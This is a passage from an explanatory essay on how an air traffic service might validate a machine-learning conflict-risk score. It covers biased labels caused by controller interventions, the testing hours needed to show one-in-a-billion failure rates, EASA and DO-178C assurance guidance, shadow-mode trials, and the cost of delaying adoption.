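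For the crossing network, only a new target would help. Engineers could rebalance the records, or suppress the entry for busy crossings, until the network gives the same score everywhere, which would be the overall recorded rate of 1.5 in 10,000. The network would no longer rank busy crossings as safer, but it would not rank them as more dangerous either, and its score there would be more than 300 times too low.

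More records would not help either. A hundred times as many would reduce the uncertainty in the recorded rate at busy crossings from about 20% to about 2%, but that rate would still depend on both how dangerous the crossings are and what share of conflicts controllers miss.

If the service knew what share of conflicts controllers miss at busy crossings and elsewhere, it could correct the records by weighting each loss. Controllers miss 1 in 500 conflicts at busy crossings and 1 in 50 elsewhere, so each loss would count as 500 conflicts at a busy crossing and 50 elsewhere. That gives 50,000 and 10,000 conflicts, the right totals. But to measure those shares, the service would have to count the conflicts controllers resolved, which the records don't identify.

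The better course is to change the label from whether a pair lost separation to whether it would have lost separation if no controller had intervened. The replay without controllers' later instructions can supply this label for every pair. The training data would then contain about 60,000 losses instead of 300, and a network that fitted them well would learn loss rates of 5% at busy crossings and 1% elsewhere.

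The service would have to define "no intervention" precisely. If controllers use the score to decide whether a pair can wait five minutes, the replay should leave out instructions for five minutes and then check whether a safe solution still exists. The network would also learn any errors in the simulator, and a held-out test with labels from the same simulator would count them as correct. Engineers could look for such errors by comparing simulated distances with radar tracks for real pairs that passed without any instruction. Those pairs are mostly the easy ones, so the check is useful but incomplete.

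### One failure in a billion hours

Even a well-chosen target leaves the question of how much testing is enough. For large passenger aircraft, according to Valentin and colleagues, the aim is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *λ*, the test must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

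e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/*λ*

With *λ* at one in a billion, the system must run for three billion hours without a failure. A single copy running continuously would take about 340,000 years. The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so if flights average two hours, the whole fleet would need 37 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the model would restart the count, because its behaviour might have changed.

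This target concerns aircraft systems rather than losses of separation, but the arithmetic applies to any rare failure. The arithmetic also depends on the test hours resembling the hours of use, and a shortcut gives reason to doubt that they do. Three billion hours of traffic under attentive controllers would provide very little evidence about pairs of aircraft that controllers leave alone.

### What aviation rules ask for

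Engineers who follow DO-178C, the industry standard for software in commercial aircraft, use tests as only one part of verification, because tests cannot show the absence of errors. They also trace each part of a conventional program back to a written requirement. Valentin and colleagues point out that engineers can't do this directly with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data.

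The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance on "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through tests. EASA's guidance adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and checking the result, which makes a W. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for. This includes defined requirements, robustness tests, monitoring in service, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data, which must also be representative.

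The crossing records would meet a narrow reading of that last demand, because they represent past traffic very well. The service is more likely to expose the error by writing down the model's intended function. If the model must estimate the risk of leaving a pair alone, a reviewer can ask which records cover pairs that controllers left alone. A complete description of the operational domain would also have to state how closely controllers watch each crossing. According to Fennedy and colleagues, EASA distinguishes explanations for users from explanations for designers and auditors. The second kind would be more useful here, because auditors can examine thousands of scores together.

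European regulators are starting to write these ideas into rules. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, linked to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, which would include a score shown to controllers. The proposal is a general framework, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply it to the regulations for each field of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing as related.

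In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI that builds on existing certification rules and industry standards. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a common process for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. Such a process can require developers to state their assumptions and keep evidence for them, but someone still has to notice when an assumption is false.

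### A trial in which nobody acts on the score

Before relying on a new system, an air traffic service can run it in shadow mode, alongside normal work. The system receives live traffic data and records its scores, but controllers don't see them, so the trial adds no risk. It can reveal problems that old records don't show, such as missing radar data, slow calculations or aircraft types absent from training.

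In the crossing example, the old network would have the same misleading success in a trial as on the held-out test, because controllers would still intervene. If 200,000 pairs of aircraft passed through the busy crossings during the trial, about 20 would lose separation, as the old network predicts. A network trained on the corrected target would predict 10,000 losses and look wrong.

The trial becomes informative if the service also records when controllers intervene. Controllers would resolve about 9,980 conflicts among pairs of aircraft that the old network had scored as safe to leave alone. Analysts would replay each case from the moment before the controller acted, to exclude instructions given only as a precaution. The result would support the corrected network and reveal the old one's errors.

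Shadow mode still cannot show how controllers will behave once they see the scores. A cautious next step would be to use high scores to draw controllers' attention to a pair of aircraft, but never to use low scores as a reason to pay a pair less attention. The service could then watch for changes in how early controllers intervene, which would show up long before there were enough losses of separation to draw conclusions from. There would still be some risk of controllers becoming complacent.

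### The cost of waiting

If the system really is better, delaying its use means more errors. In the disagreement calculation, controllers made 5,000 errors in 100,000 cases and the system made 1,000, so every 100,000 cases handled without the system would include 4,000 avoidable errors. People who favour early use can fairly object that demanding perfect evidence ignores these errors and holds the system to a standard that nobody applies to existing practice.

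That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. The system makes 400 errors in ordinary cases and 600 in the shortcut cases, while controllers make 4,950 and 50. If an error in a shortcut case does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the two are equal when

400 + 600*k* = 4,950 + 50*k*

which gives *k* ≈ 8.3. Above that, the system does more harm than the controllers despite making a fifth as many errors. Its advantage also disappears if the shortcut cases grow from 1% of the total to about 8%, even with all errors counted alike. A service that has not found the subgroup can estimate neither number.

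The decision also depends on how safe the existing system is. Valentin and colleagues note that the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation is already within a factor of 10 to 100 of the one-in-a-billion target. A new system there could reduce safety much more than it could improve it. Waiting to adopt a new system would do more harm in a hospital with too few specialists, where many patients now get a wrong diagnosis or none.

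How long the service waits before using the system should depend on what the next test could reveal. Nobody can wait for three billion hours of flight, but a replay of past traffic might take only weeks and could reverse the decision. Meanwhile, the service could use the system for cases where independent evidence is available and leave the others to controllers. Delaying the original crossing score would not reduce safety, because controllers cannot tell from it which aircraft to leave alone.
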